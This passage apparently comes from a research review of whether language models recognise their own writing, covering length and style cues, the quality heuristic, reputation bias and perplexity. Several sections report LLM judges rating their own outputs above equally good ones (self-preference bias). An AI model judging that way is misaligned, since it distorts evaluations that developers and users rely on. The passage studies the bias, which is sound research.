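Leinonen and Denny (2026), in *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic*, provide a useful check on how much length can explain. They asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to do exercises from a first-year programming course at the University of Auckland, then asked it how likely it was that a language model had written each answer, whether its own or a student's.

On a reflective writing exercise, GPT-4o's answers averaged 2,329 characters and the students' averaged 440. GPT-4o rated its own answers 87% likely to be machine-written and the students' 69%, as we would expect if it took length as a sign of machine writing. On a question that called for one sentence, its answers were still more than twice as long as the students' (215 characters against 92), but it rated the students' answers as more likely to be machine-written (74% against 69%). When Leinonen and Denny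 told it to write like a student with plenty of typos, its answers to that question were the longest of all, at 306 characters, but their average rating fell to 52%.

A rule that treats longer text as machine-written can't produce that reversal. Leinonen and Denny suggest that polish and wordiness gave the reflective answers away, and that typos and informality disguised the others. This is their inference, since GPT-4o gave only a percentage or a yes or no, with no explanation.

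Yuan and colleagues asked their models for reasons and counted the cues that six of the models mentioned when judging a sample of 120 machine-written texts. GPT-4o mentioned structure or formatting in 91% of its explanations when it correctly called a text machine-written, and in 33% when it wrongly called a text human. Specific detail tended to mislead the older models. Mixtral 8x22B, from 2024, mentioned it in 40% of its correct judgements and 66% of its mistakes. Coherence came up about equally often in correct and mistaken judgements.

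Some models misjudged their own writing. GPT-3.5 judged its own piece on unreliable narrators to be human, saying that such detailed literary analysis was beyond a language model. Mixtral treated the sensory details in its own travel writing as signs of real experience, while GPT-5.5 treated the same details as signs of a machine making up an anecdote. A model's stated reasons may not have affected its verdict, so we can't be certain what these models relied on. If the explanations are roughly accurate, though, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral noticed a real feature of the text but attributed it to the wrong writer, as the base Llama did with length.

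### Rewording the texts

Another way to find out what a model relies on is to change the text and see whether its verdict changes. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had models answer multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles and give a short reason for each answer. Each model then had to say which of two answers it had written. In the main experiment, its own answer was always wrong and the competing model's was always right. In some of these tests, a separate model first replaced two words in the answer written by the model being tested with synonyms.

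The edit barely changed the length and did not change the layout or meaning, but the judges identified their own answers as theirs less often. The drop was larger in the more capable models. Something other than length and formatting therefore affects these judgements, and word choice is the natural candidate.

In four other models, the score fell by only one to three percentage points. Two of them had started below 50%, so a lower score took them further from chance. Mistral Small, for example, went from 8.3% to 7.1%. The edit made it slightly less likely to pick its own answer, but didn't make the two answers harder to tell apart.

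Mahbub and Feng checked whether the synonyms had made the answers worse, and human annotators saw no difference in quality across 500 examples. They also found that a judge's preference between two answers shifted more when the edited answer was its own than when both came from other models. However, they edited only one answer in each pair, so the judges may have been avoiding whichever text contained two slightly unexpected words. Editing both answers would help rule this out.

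Rewriting code had a less consistent effect. Mahbub and Feng had another model rewrite programs by Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B in a different idiom without changing the comments or output. Recognition fell against most competitors, but Llama 3.1 70B's score against Mistral 7B rose from 33% to 56%.

Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove differences of style by having each judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own words. The judges' scores went up, though they should have fallen towards chance if the judges had relied on style alone. Mahbub and Feng conclude that, when no stylistic difference is left, a judge picks the answer it agrees with as its own.

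This looks like the right explanation, and it fits the guess that Llama used the article to recognise its one-sentence summaries. A model can identify an answer as its own because the answer makes the choice the model would have made. In a test, this recognition of its opinions could be mistaken for recognition of its style. The paraphrase also makes the question a little odd, since the judge had by then worded both answers.

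Paraphrasing had opposite effects on self-recognition in two much older models. In *AI Content Self-Detection for Transformer-based Large Language Models* (2023), ChatGPT could detect text it had written from scratch but not reliably text it had paraphrased, while Claude showed the opposite pattern.

### Finding an edited passage

In *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, Zhu, Bassman and colleagues tested recognition within a single text, using six frontier models and 36,000 stories. One model wrote a story, and either the same model or a different one changed part of it. The first model then had to identify the changed part. The models did better than random guessing throughout, but accuracy varied widely between pairs of models. One model could find a second model's edits more easily than the second model could find its own. Accuracy was lower in longer stories, and edits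 near the beginning or end were the hardest to find.

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) points out that models are biased towards answering "yes" when asked whether they detected a change. Asking which passage changed avoids this problem, because a bias towards "yes" doesn't help a model choose the right passage.

But a reader who had written none of the story could often find the edited passage too. Most of the story is in one style, so the reader can look for the part that doesn't fit. An edit can also disturb the plot, for instance by having a character put on a coat she is already wearing. A reader can use either clue without knowing anything about their own style.

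Models do worse on passages at the beginning or end of a story, which have neighbours on only one side to compare them with. This gives some support to the explanation, since a model that compared each passage with a stored idea of its own style would not have this reason to do worse there. However, models may also read the edges of a text differently for unrelated reasons.

A fairer test of whether a model knows its own style would give the same stories to a third model that wrote no part of them. If the third model read as well as the author but found fewer of the edits, the author's knowledge of its own style could explain the difference. Another check is to look at the stories in which a model edited its own work. The changed passage in these stories is in the author's own style, so if the author can still find it, it is probably noticing a break in the story rather than a change in style.

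## Claiming the better text or the better-known author

A model asked which of two texts it wrote can pick the one that seems better. St. Amand and colleagues call this the quality heuristic. It requires no information about the model's own style, and its score depends on how good the model's writing is compared with its rivals'. Suppose ten models agree on how their texts rank in quality, and each always claims the better text. The best writer scores 100%. The fifth-best writes better than five of its nine rivals and scores 56%, and the worst scores 0%. The average is 50%, because the two models in any pairing claim the same text and only one of them wrote it.

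If models A and B follow the same rule for picking their own text, the share of pairs in which A picks its own text over B's and the share in which B picks its own over A's add up to 1. The rule could be about quality or something else, such as "the longer text is mine". A sum above 1 means that the models pick their own texts more often than a shared rule can explain. Knowing their own styles would explain this, but so would a difference in taste, if each model prefers its own way of writing.

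### The "best" answer

Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, were the first to explain self-recognition scores in this way. They adapted the security questions that banks use to check a customer's identity. Ten chat models, including three Claude 3 models, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, each wrote 500 questions whose answers were meant to help them tell themselves apart from other models. All ten then answered a sample of the questions without knowing their purpose, and the researchers discarded answers that named a model or its developer. Finally, each model was shown a question with two, three or five answers and had to pick its own, more than 45,000 times.

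Some questions required the models to invent something, such as an entity with three unique powers, while others had a correct answer. One was how many times the letter "e" appears in "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". The ten models' answers ranged from three, which is correct, to eight. A judge that could count, and assumed it had also counted correctly when it first answered, would claim the correct answer as its own, whoever wrote it.

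About half the models scored above chance, and some of the others scored well below it. Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 picked its own over Opus's only 30% of the time. The models largely agreed on whose answers to claim, and their ranking resembled public leaderboards of model ability, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Davidson and colleagues concluded that the models looked for the "best" answer, regardless of its source. The pattern held when they limited answers to 100 or 250 words, so large differences in length can't explain it.

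The models' choices also stayed much the same when the researchers showed them the same answers but asked which one they preferred, without mentioning authorship. In another test, each model saw answers to two unrelated questions, with the questions hidden, and many models' choices moved towards 50%. Each answer still had its author's habits of phrasing, but the judge could no longer compare how well the answers handled the same request. This favours quality over style as the explanation, although a change of topic may also make style harder to compare.

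The models did best on answers with stock openings or refusals. Llama 3 70B often began by complimenting the user, and Claude 3 Opus often said that, as an AI system, it could not help, and then helped. With answers limited to 100 words, Opus recognised 62% of its plain answers and 82% of those with such an opening. Across the ten models, the average was 50.5% for plain answers and 56.9% for answers with a stock opening. The 50.5% is almost exactly what would be expected from a shared ranking, though the comparison is rough because each model had a different set of plain answers. The increase for stock openings could reflect a little own-style knowledge, since a model might know that it tends to compliment the user.

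The sum for Opus and GPT-3.5 is 0.88 + 0.30, or 1.18. So even with two such different values, the pair showed some preference for their own answers on top of the shared ranking.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that the heuristic comes from post-training, when developers show a model competing answers and train it towards the ones people prefer. The model may then treat any answer people would prefer as the kind it gives, even one it could never have written. If different companies' annotators have similar tastes, their models will have similar rankings. This is a conjecture, and the researchers had no independent measure of how good the answers were.

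The low scores of weak models are the most informative part of these results. GPT-3.5 could not have learned from its own answers that they were better than Opus's, so it must have learned to claim the better text from some other source. A strong model that claims the better text could have learned to do so from the same source, or it might have learned that it writes well, which would be a crude form of knowledge about its own style.

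### Crediting famous models

A model can also attribute good writing to whichever author has the best reputation. Bai and colleagues found this bias in 2025 when they asked ten models which of the ten had written each text. The texts were short essays and explanations on subjects such as remote work and renewable energy.

The models were right 10.3% of the time on texts of about 100 words and 10.9% on texts of about 500 words, compared with 10% for guessing. (The paper's results section reverses these two figures, but its introduction and significance tests support this order.) Neither figure differs reliably from 10% if the sample is the 1,000 texts, as in the paper's tests. If all 10,000 guesses counted separately, 10.9% would be three standard errors above chance, but ten models' guesses about the same text are not independent. In either case, an advantage of less than one percentage point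 is of little use.

The wrong guesses are more informative than the score. On the longer texts, 97.7% of guesses named a GPT or Claude model, though these models had written only 40% of the texts. On the shorter texts, the share was 94.0%. GPT-4.1 named itself every time, so it identified all of its own texts but also claimed every other model's. Most of the other models never named themselves. Only five did so on the short texts and four on the long ones.

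When Bai and colleagues asked "Who are you?", nine of the ten models always named the right family. GLM-4.5 instead named Claude half the time. When asked whether it had written each text, it also answered yes for nearly half of them. Bai and colleagues connect the two results because GLM associated Claude with good writing and often identified itself as Claude.

Four of the models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.5) produced reasoning that the researchers could read. They often described GPT, Claude and Gemini as top-tier models and attributed high-quality writing to them. GLM, which is itself Chinese, suggested that a Chinese model might have "certain stylistic patterns or limitations". It also took the word "flash" in Gemini's name as a sign of speed over depth. GPT-5 once ruled itself out on the grounds that GPT-5 did not exist yet.

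In another case, GPT-5 attributed a text to Claude on the grounds that Claude often wrote "not merely X but Y". Gemini had written the text, and used "not merely" more than any other of the ten models in the study. If GPT-5's explanation is accurate, it detected a real habit but attributed it to the wrong model.

Reputation bias and the quality heuristic both start from a judgement that a text is good, but they can lead to opposite answers. A DeepSeek model that follows the quality heuristic will claim a well-written essay as its own, while one that follows reputation will credit it to GPT or Claude. Which one a model follows may depend on the question. Davidson and colleagues asked models to find their own answer among several, so every model had to claim one. Bai and colleagues offered a list of famous names, so a model could credit a text to one of those instead.

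Models that score near 10% may still have had information about style, because any set of guesses that ignores the text will score 10% in this pool. A strong bias about who writes well could have outweighed that information. The bias seems much weaker in the newest models, at least when they have to name a company. Claude Opus 5.5 names companies more reliably than it could by crediting good writing to the most famous one.

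### Accuracy and the rating gap

St. Amand and colleagues tested the quality heuristic on many more models. They measured quality by each model's rating on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the votes. For each judge, the researchers compared its accuracy against each rival with the gap between the two models' ratings. They ran three of the 21 models both with and without step-by-step reasoning and counted each version separately. One model had no rating, which left 23 judges.

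When pairs of texts appeared in a user message, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 points by which the judge outranked its rival. Judges scored almost perfectly against much weaker models and below chance against stronger ones. We would expect a similar slope from a judge that shared the voters' taste and claimed whichever text it preferred. Its accuracy would rise from 50% against an equal to 64% against a model 100 points weaker, a gain of 14 percentage points.

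After the researchers adjusted for differences between judges and between kinds of text, the rating gap explained 23% to 34% of the variation in accuracy (R² of 0.23 to 0.34), depending on the format. But an Arena rating is an average over many people and many requests, so it is weak evidence of which of two answers a particular model would find better. Perceived quality could therefore explain more of the variation than the rating gap does.

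The researchers also measured perceived quality more directly by giving 18 of the models almost the same prompt but asking which text was of higher quality. When the models saw two texts at once, those that most often preferred their own texts also recognised them most often. The R² between the two rates ranged from 0.61 to 0.89, depending on the kind of text. When the models saw one text at a time, it ranged from 0.04 to 0.75. Scores in that format cluster near 50%, which leaves less variation to explain.

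The slope was also lower for single texts, at about 6 points per 100 compared with 15 for pairs. Half of the score for single texts is the judge's hit rate on its own texts, which doesn't depend on the rival, so this scoring halves the slope. After correcting for this, the slope for pairs was only about 1.3 times as steep when the texts were in a user message and about the same when they were in assistant turns, so the heuristic seems to work similarly in every format.

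Differences in quality might interfere with recognition on the sensitive questions. GPT-OSS 120B refuses to answer most of these questions, and it identified its own responses much better one at a time than in pairs. St. Amand and colleagues attribute the difference to its refusals. One possible explanation is that a refusal looks familiar on its own but looks worse next to a full and helpful answer.

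### Models of equal rating

The same analysis provides the best evidence that quality isn't the whole explanation. If judges relied only on quality, and the ratings captured it, they should score 50% against a rival with the same rating. St. Amand and colleagues used their fitted line to estimate each judge's accuracy at a rating gap of zero. When the pairs were presented in a user message, the estimates for 21 of the 23 judges were above 50%, and for 17 of them the whole 95% interval was above it. The mean was 59.9%. The table gives the estimates for some of the models, all without step-by-step reasoning except Gemini 2.5 Pro.

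| Judge | Pairs, user message | Single texts, user message | Pairs, assistant turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78.4% | 51.4% | 71.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.0% | 51.4% | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72.2% | 61.5% | 79.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3% | 55.4% | 56.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0% | 60.1% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 51.5% | 49.9% | 50.2% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.2% | 52.8% | not reported |
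| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 44.0% | 45.9% | 51.3% |
| Mean of all evaluators | 59.9% | 54.0% | 59.8% |

If the slope is 15 points per 100, an average judge would score at chance against a rival rated about 66 points higher, and below chance only against rivals rated higher than that.

GPT-4.1 did better on single texts, where its balanced accuracy was 60.1%, than on pairs, where it got only 53% right. Under the bell-curve assumptions behind d′, a judge with that accuracy on single texts should get at least 64% of pairs right. Seeing the two texts together seems to have misled GPT-4.1, and a plausible explanation is that it tended to claim the better one.

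The 64.3% estimate for Llama 3.1 8B is less secure than some of the others because it comes from extending a straight line beyond the data, using a slope that all the judges share. Llama 3.1 8B is rated 1211 and the next-lowest model is rated 1293, so it was never compared with a model of equal rating.

St. Amand and colleagues also separately analysed pairs of models rated within 20 points of each other, which avoids this problem. In the full data, higher-rated judges recognised their own texts more often, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.80 in pairwise comparisons. Among closely matched models, the correlations fell to between 0.03 and 0.27. Some judges still beat chance, but few comparisons remained, and a larger share of them involved two models from the same company.

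### What equal ratings leave uncontrolled

Two models with the same rating can still write very differently. One might be better at programming and the other at summaries. One might write longer answers or get more of the test questions right. St. Amand and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for length or correctness.

These gaps matter less if every judge uses the same cue. If all the judges claimed the longer text, wordy models would score above 50% against equally rated models, terse models would score below it, and the average would stay at about 50%. The actual average was 59.9%, which corresponds to a sum of about 1.2 for two equally rated models, and nearly all the judges were above chance. A shared preference for length, formatting or correct answers can't explain why almost all the judges do well, though it can explain why one does.

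A cue that favours each judge's own text could explain it, and correctness can be such a cue. Suppose two equally good models solve a programming problem and each makes a different mistake. A model that missed a mistake while writing may well miss it again while judging, but detect the other model's. Each would then judge its own program correct and claim it. Both judges would be right about authorship, and the sum would be 2, although neither used any information about its style. The same could happen with length, if a model trained to write briefly also judges long answers to be padded.

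Mahbub and Feng's paraphrasing experiment suggests that this happens, because judges claimed answers they agreed with even after paraphrasing had removed the differences in wording. The judge's own opinion of the two texts would therefore be a stricter control than the public's. St. Amand and colleagues measured the judge's opinion, but compared it with recognition only across whole sets of texts. They don't report how often a model claimed its own text when it thought the other one was better, which is when the quality heuristic and own-style knowledge give different answers.

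The mean of 59.9% shows that most of these models favour their own texts for reasons other than a shared ranking of quality. Part of this may come from each model knowing its own style, and part from its own taste or its agreement with its own answers.

### From recognition to preference

Recognition and preference could also be closely related because a model prefers text that it recognises as its own. Panickssery and colleagues proposed this in 2024 to explain self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own output above output that people consider equally good.

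Panickssery and colleagues first checked whether the models' preferences for their own summaries were justified. People with humanities degrees made 900 comparisons between the models' news summaries. They preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time. GPT-4's own self-preference score was 0.71 on XSUM and 0.91 on CNN/DailyMail. Both scores are averages that include comparisons with human-written summaries, but the researchers judged the preference out of proportion to the difference in quality.

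They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which means they trained the finished models further on a small set of examples. Each example showed two summaries of an article and gave the correct answer to "which did you write?". The examples covered 500 articles, and the researchers tested the models on others. Self-preference rose with recognition in a nearly straight line, although none of the training examples involved judging which summary was better.

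To check that fine-tuning itself wasn't responsible, the researchers trained other copies on tasks unrelated to authorship, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. The table shows the results for GPT-3.5, where a score of 0.5 is chance.

| What GPT-3.5 learned to pick | XSUM recognition | XSUM preference | CNN/DailyMail recognition | CNN/DailyMail preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
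| No further training | 0.535 | 0.582 | 0.481 | 0.431 |
| Its own summary (XSUM) | 0.896 | 0.898 | 0.738 | 0.750 |
| Its own summary (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.764 | 0.787 | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| The longer summary (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.574 | 0.572 | 0.169 | 0.188 |
| The summary with more vowels (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.608 | 0.586 | 0.176 | 0.171 |
| The more readable summary (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.450 | 0.416 | 0.617 | 0.629 |

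The models trained on other tasks fall on the same line, which Panickssery and colleagues take as support for their hypothesis. I think it weakens their argument. A model that had learned to pick the longer summary stopped claiming or preferring its own CNN/DailyMail summaries, presumably because they were usually the shorter ones. It seems to have picked the longer summary whatever the question was. All the prompts show two summaries of an article and ask for a "1" or a "2", so a habit from one task could easily carry over to another. If training on length moves both scores together, it is only weak evidence that recognition causes preference when training on authorship does the same.

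The paper reports that both models exceeded 90% accuracy after training, but in its detailed results, Llama 2's average recognition score on XSUM is only 0.454 after training on that dataset.

Another of their checks tested whether higher quality had caused the recognition. Judges did not generally prefer the fine-tuned models' summaries to the originals', and gave the fine-tuned models' summaries an average score of 0.46. The fine-tuned models had therefore not become better at recognising themselves by becoming better writers. But a model that follows the quality heuristic could score higher just by judging its existing text more favourably, and this check does not rule that out.

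### Telling the judge who wrote the text

Researchers can use labels to change which text a model treats as its own, without training it. Panickssery and colleagues labelled each summary with its author's name and sometimes swapped the names. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference for its own summaries fell from 0.73 with correct labels to 0.32 with swapped ones, so it usually preferred whichever summary had its name on it. On CNN/DailyMail, the preference fell only from 0.94 to 0.89, and Llama 2's preferences barely changed on either dataset. Because the labels used real names, GPT-4 may also have favoured its own name because it associates that name with good writing.

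In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested labels that didn't name a model. They asked ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to choose 20 story ideas from a list of 200. The models wrote nothing, so their selections had no prose style, but a simple classifier could still identify which of the ten had made a selection 50.7% of the time. The models then rated the selections on a seven-point scale. Every model rated selections higher when they were labelled "your own selection" than when they were labelled "another language model", by an average of 0.43 points. Who had really chosen the ideas made no detectable difference to the ratings.

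Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average rating. This advantage shrank to 0.003 points after Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same ratings. Believing that something is its own work can therefore lead a model to rate it higher, but these models showed no sign of forming that belief without labels. The researchers suggest that the pattern in the selections may have been too faint for the judges to recognise.

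In a study of medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that judges preferred their own answers when the authors' names were hidden. Showing the real names reduced this preference by about 8%, although the researchers had expected it to increase. If the judges had preferred their own answers mainly because they recognised them, hiding the names should have weakened the preference at least a little.

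Much apparent self-preference may not depend on authorship. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) looked at questions that the judge had itself got wrong. On such questions the judge may be unsure which answer is right and sometimes pick its own by accident, so they replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer and asked again. On reading comprehension, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 33.5% chance of being the better one, and gave other models' wrong answers a chance 7.6 points higher. Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers a 35.3% chance, only 6.5 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. On everyday requests, however, Gemma 2 9B still favoured its own inferior answers by 22.9 points.

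*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) similarly reports that models share a preference for AI-written text, and that models acting as judges show no detectable extra preference for their own.

Other results do link self-recognition to self-preference. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), nine judge models favoured their own outputs more strongly when they identified them as their own, especially on programming problems. Recognition could be the cause. But the same pattern would appear if judges simply claimed the text they thought was better, because a judge that overrated one of its programs would also be more likely to claim it.

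### Training a model to claim another model's text

St. Amand and colleagues tested whether a model's preference depends on who wrote the text by training models to give the wrong answer. They first fine-tuned three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3.0 30B, to recognise their own texts. The models then ranked their own and other models' answers to the 805 instructions in the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. After training on pairs of chat answers, GPT-OSS ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher on average, and Qwen 0.45 places higher. Llama ranked its own answers lower in five of seven training conditions.

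Next, they trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim texts by Qwen 3.0 30B, and Qwen to claim texts by the larger GPT-OSS 120B. After this training, GPT-OSS 20B ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher, and Qwen ranked those of GPT-OSS 120B 0.33 places higher. The researchers reasoned that if training only made a model better at telling styles apart, it would not change which text the model preferred. Because each model's preference shifted towards the texts it had learned to claim, they argue that preference depends on which text a model claims as its own.

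This is better evidence than the fine-tuning experiments of 2024, because ranking several answers is different from choosing between "1" and "2". But there is still a simpler possible explanation, which is that training rewarded GPT-OSS for picking texts with Qwen's characteristics, and the model may have kept picking them when the question changed. Training it to pick Qwen's texts in answer to a question that didn't mention authorship would have shown whether the word "your" made any difference.

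These experiments are also the clearest reason not to treat a high score after training as evidence of earlier own-style knowledge. A model that can distinguish two styles, but can't identify which is its own, can learn which to claim from the training labels, just as it could from labelled examples in a prompt. GPT-OSS learned to claim Qwen's texts in the same way, even though Qwen's style is not its own. Since the training works with or without earlier own-style knowledge, its success should not change our estimate of how much of that knowledge the model had.

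Training sometimes transfers to new material, which could mean that the model has learned something general about its style. GPT-3.5's training transferred between the two news datasets. In St. Amand and colleagues' experiments, training on one kind of text improved recognition of others on average, but Qwen's accuracy rose by 33 points on programming problems and fell by 17 on summaries and 28 on sensitive questions. If Qwen had learned a reliable description of its own style, it should not have become worse at recognising two of the other kinds of text. Even where transfer succeeds, the model's general knowledge of its style may have come from this training.

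After training on two examples, GPT-3.5's recognition score on XSUM rose from 0.535 to 0.631, and after ten it reached 0.674. A model can't learn much about a style from two examples, so this could mean that the examples brought out something the model already knew. But the copy of GPT-3.5 that had learned to count vowels in XSUM summaries, with no examples about authorship, scored 0.600 on the same test.

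## How predictable the text is to the model

How predictable a text is depends on the reader, whereas anyone can see which of two texts is longer and most readers will agree on which is better. A sentence that one model predicts easily may be hard for another to predict, so a model's own predictions could give it evidence about authorship that no other reader can get from the text.

Predictability can explain self-recognition in two ways. In the simple account, a model labels any text it can easily predict as its own. In the comparative account, it does this when it predicts the text better than some other writer would.

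### Perplexity, entropy and likelihood ratios

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a whole text. For a text of *T* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*T*) × Σ log *p*(token | earlier tokens))

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token before seeing it. An easier way to reach the same number is to multiply the probabilities together, take the *T*th root and divide 1 by the result. Suppose a model gives four tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.25. Their product is 0.04, the fourth root of 0.04 is 0.447, and the perplexity is 1/0.447, or 2.24. The model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.24 equally likely tokens each time. With probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1, the product is 0.001 and the perplexity is 5.62.

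Entropy measures the model's uncertainty at a single step, before the next token arrives:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*)

The sum covers every token *v* that could come next. If a model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, its entropy is 1.04 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Perplexity depends on which tokens the writer used, while entropy depends only on the model's predictions. The two usually rise and fall together, but when a model is almost certain of the next token and is wrong, its entropy is low and its surprise (−log *p* for the token that came next) is large.

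The log-likelihood ratio compares two possible writers, A and B:

log-likelihood ratio = log *p*A(text) − log *p*B(text)

Suppose the two sets of probabilities above come from two models reading the same four tokens. Model A gives the text a probability of 0.04 and model B gives it 0.001, so A was 40 times as likely to produce it. The natural logarithm of 40 is about 3.7. If A and B are the only candidates and were equally likely to begin with, the odds are 40 to one in favour of A.

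The table adds two more four-token texts, again with invented figures.

| Text | Perplexity for A | Perplexity for B | Likelihood ratio, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 2.24 | 5.62 | 40 |
| Famous quotation | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1 |
| Odd sentence typical of A | 5.62 | 10 | 10 |

We can't infer authorship from low perplexity without comparing it with the perplexity for another possible author. The quotation is by far the easiest text for A to predict, but it is no evidence that A wrote it. The odd sentence favours A as the author by ten to one, even though it is much harder for A to predict.

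Forensic linguists also use the predictability of a text to test whether a human suspect wrote it. In *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024), Nini, Halvani and colleagues calculate how likely a disputed document is under a model of the suspect's grammar, then divide that by its likelihood under a model of a reference population's grammar. This ratio did better than seven other methods in tests on 12 datasets.

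The accuracy of authorship tests depends heavily on the texts used for comparison. Nini and colleagues describe a test of an older method, which compares a document with texts by "impostors" who did not write it. On chat logs, the method was right 92% of the time when the impostors' texts were also chat logs, 74% when they were blogs, and 54% when they were business emails or academic articles. A language model that compared its own writing only with typical human prose would have a similar problem, because almost any chat model's answer would look more like its own writing than like the human prose.

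### Does a model claim what it can predict?

Ackerman and Panickssery tested the simple account on Llama 3 8B Instruct in 2024. For each pair of texts, they divided the perplexity of Llama's own text by that of the other text. They checked whether this ratio correlated with how strongly Llama's answers favoured its own text when it was asked which one it wrote. If Llama picks the text that is easier for it to predict, the correlation should be strongly negative. The table gives the results for pairs with a human-written text.

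| Texts | Median perplexity ratio, own to human | Pairs in which Llama's text had lower perplexity | Correlation with Llama's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 0.11 | 99% | −0.04 |
| CNN/DailyMail summaries | 0.53 | 80% | 0.04 |
| DOLLY answers | 0.74 | 64% | 0.06 |
| XSUM one-sentence summaries | 0.91 | 54% | −0.01 |

Perplexity would have identified Llama's own continuations almost perfectly, but Llama's choices were almost unrelated to it. Ackerman and Panickssery also compared Llama's texts with those of other models. Across all 18 comparisons, the correlation between perplexity and Llama's choices was never larger than 0.16. It was positive in 16 of them, though the simple account predicts a negative one. They also found no correlation when Llama judged one text at a time.

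Llama's accuracy is even stronger evidence. A judge that always claimed the more predictable continuation as its own would have been right 99% of the time, but when Llama judged the continuations one at a time, it favoured its own over the human one in only 65.8% of cases. Llama would have done better in most of the comparisons by relying on perplexity alone.

A weak correlation can be misleading when one of the quantities hardly varies. Suppose Llama always claimed the text with the lower perplexity as its own, with the same confidence each time. On the continuations, that text would almost always be its own, so its choices would hardly vary and the correlation would be only about −0.27. On XSUM, where Llama's own text was the more predictable one only about half the time, the correlation would be about −0.80. Both figures assume that the logarithms of the perplexity ratios follow a bell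 curve. The measured correlations were much closer to zero, with 95% intervals of −0.07 to 0.00 for the continuations and −0.13 to 0.11 for XSUM. We can therefore reject this rule on both datasets, though the continuations alone would have been weaker evidence than one would expect from the 99%.

Llama may still have used its predictions in some other way. Perplexity is an average over the whole text, so a judgement that depended on two or three telling words might barely correlate with it. Perplexity also reflects how difficult the content is. The name of an obscure village is hard for every reader to predict, so it raises a text's perplexity whoever wrote it. A model that made a comparison with another writer would cancel out this shared difficulty, and its verdicts could be almost uncorrelated with its raw perplexity.

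Ackerman and Panickssery may also have measured perplexity without the article, although Llama had the article when it judged. If so, they tested a weaker signal than the one available to Llama. *LLM Self-Recognition* reports that Llama 3.1 8B could predict its own short summaries of BBC articles better than human ones in about 99% of random pairings when the prompt was included, but in only 48% when it was not. The XSUM articles are also from the BBC, and the 54% in the table is much closer to the second figure. Differences between the two studies' models and prompts could also explain the 54%. The problem affects the continuations much less, since perplexity identified Llama's text there almost every time.

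### Predictable text and better text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that a model's preference for its own text is really a preference for text with low perplexity. They asked eight models to choose the better of two responses from Arena, where people had already voted on the same pairs. GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference. It agreed with the voters in 94.5% of the pairs where they preferred its response, but in only 42.5% of those where they preferred the other model's.

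To find the cause, Wataoka and colleagues grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two responses for six open models. They couldn't do this for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 because they couldn't obtain those models' probabilities. Four of the six favoured the more predictable response more strongly than people did. Among pairs with the same difference in perplexity, these four were about as likely to prefer their own response as another model's. All six models' own responses were more predictable to them on average, so a preference for predictable text would tend to favour their own writing even if they couldn't recognise it.

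Wataoka and colleagues found that several Llama models also favoured predictable text when judging responses by other models, so recognition of their own work can't explain the result. But favouring predictable text doesn't always lead to self-preference. One of the four open models, oasst-pythia-12b, favoured predictable responses and could predict its own more easily, but its self-preference score was slightly negative. The explanation also remains untested for GPT-4, which had the highest self-preference score. They suggest that a capable model may instead favour responses that follow its own policies. In one example, people preferred a plain list of blue items, but GPT-4 preferred its own list, which began with a disclaimer that it couldn't see physical objects.

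This result is compatible with Ackerman and Panickssery's, because Wataoka and colleagues asked which response was better, while Ackerman and Panickssery asked who wrote it. The quality heuristic could connect the two results. If a judge prefers predictable text and claims to have written the text it prefers, it will tend to claim predictable text. But the connection may be weak. For example, if predictability correlates with preference at 0.35, preference correlates with claims of authorship at 0.5, and predictability is related to claims only through preference, then the correlation between predictability and claims is the product of the two, or about 0.18. Llama 3 8B didn't show even that much correlation, and most of its correlations had the opposite sign to the one expected.

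In newer studies, too, perplexity explains only part of a judge's preference. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports a correlation of only −0.3 to −0.4 between the preference of its judge, M-Prometheus 14B, and the difference in log perplexity between two answers. The judge also favoured English answers over Chinese ones at the same difference in perplexity.

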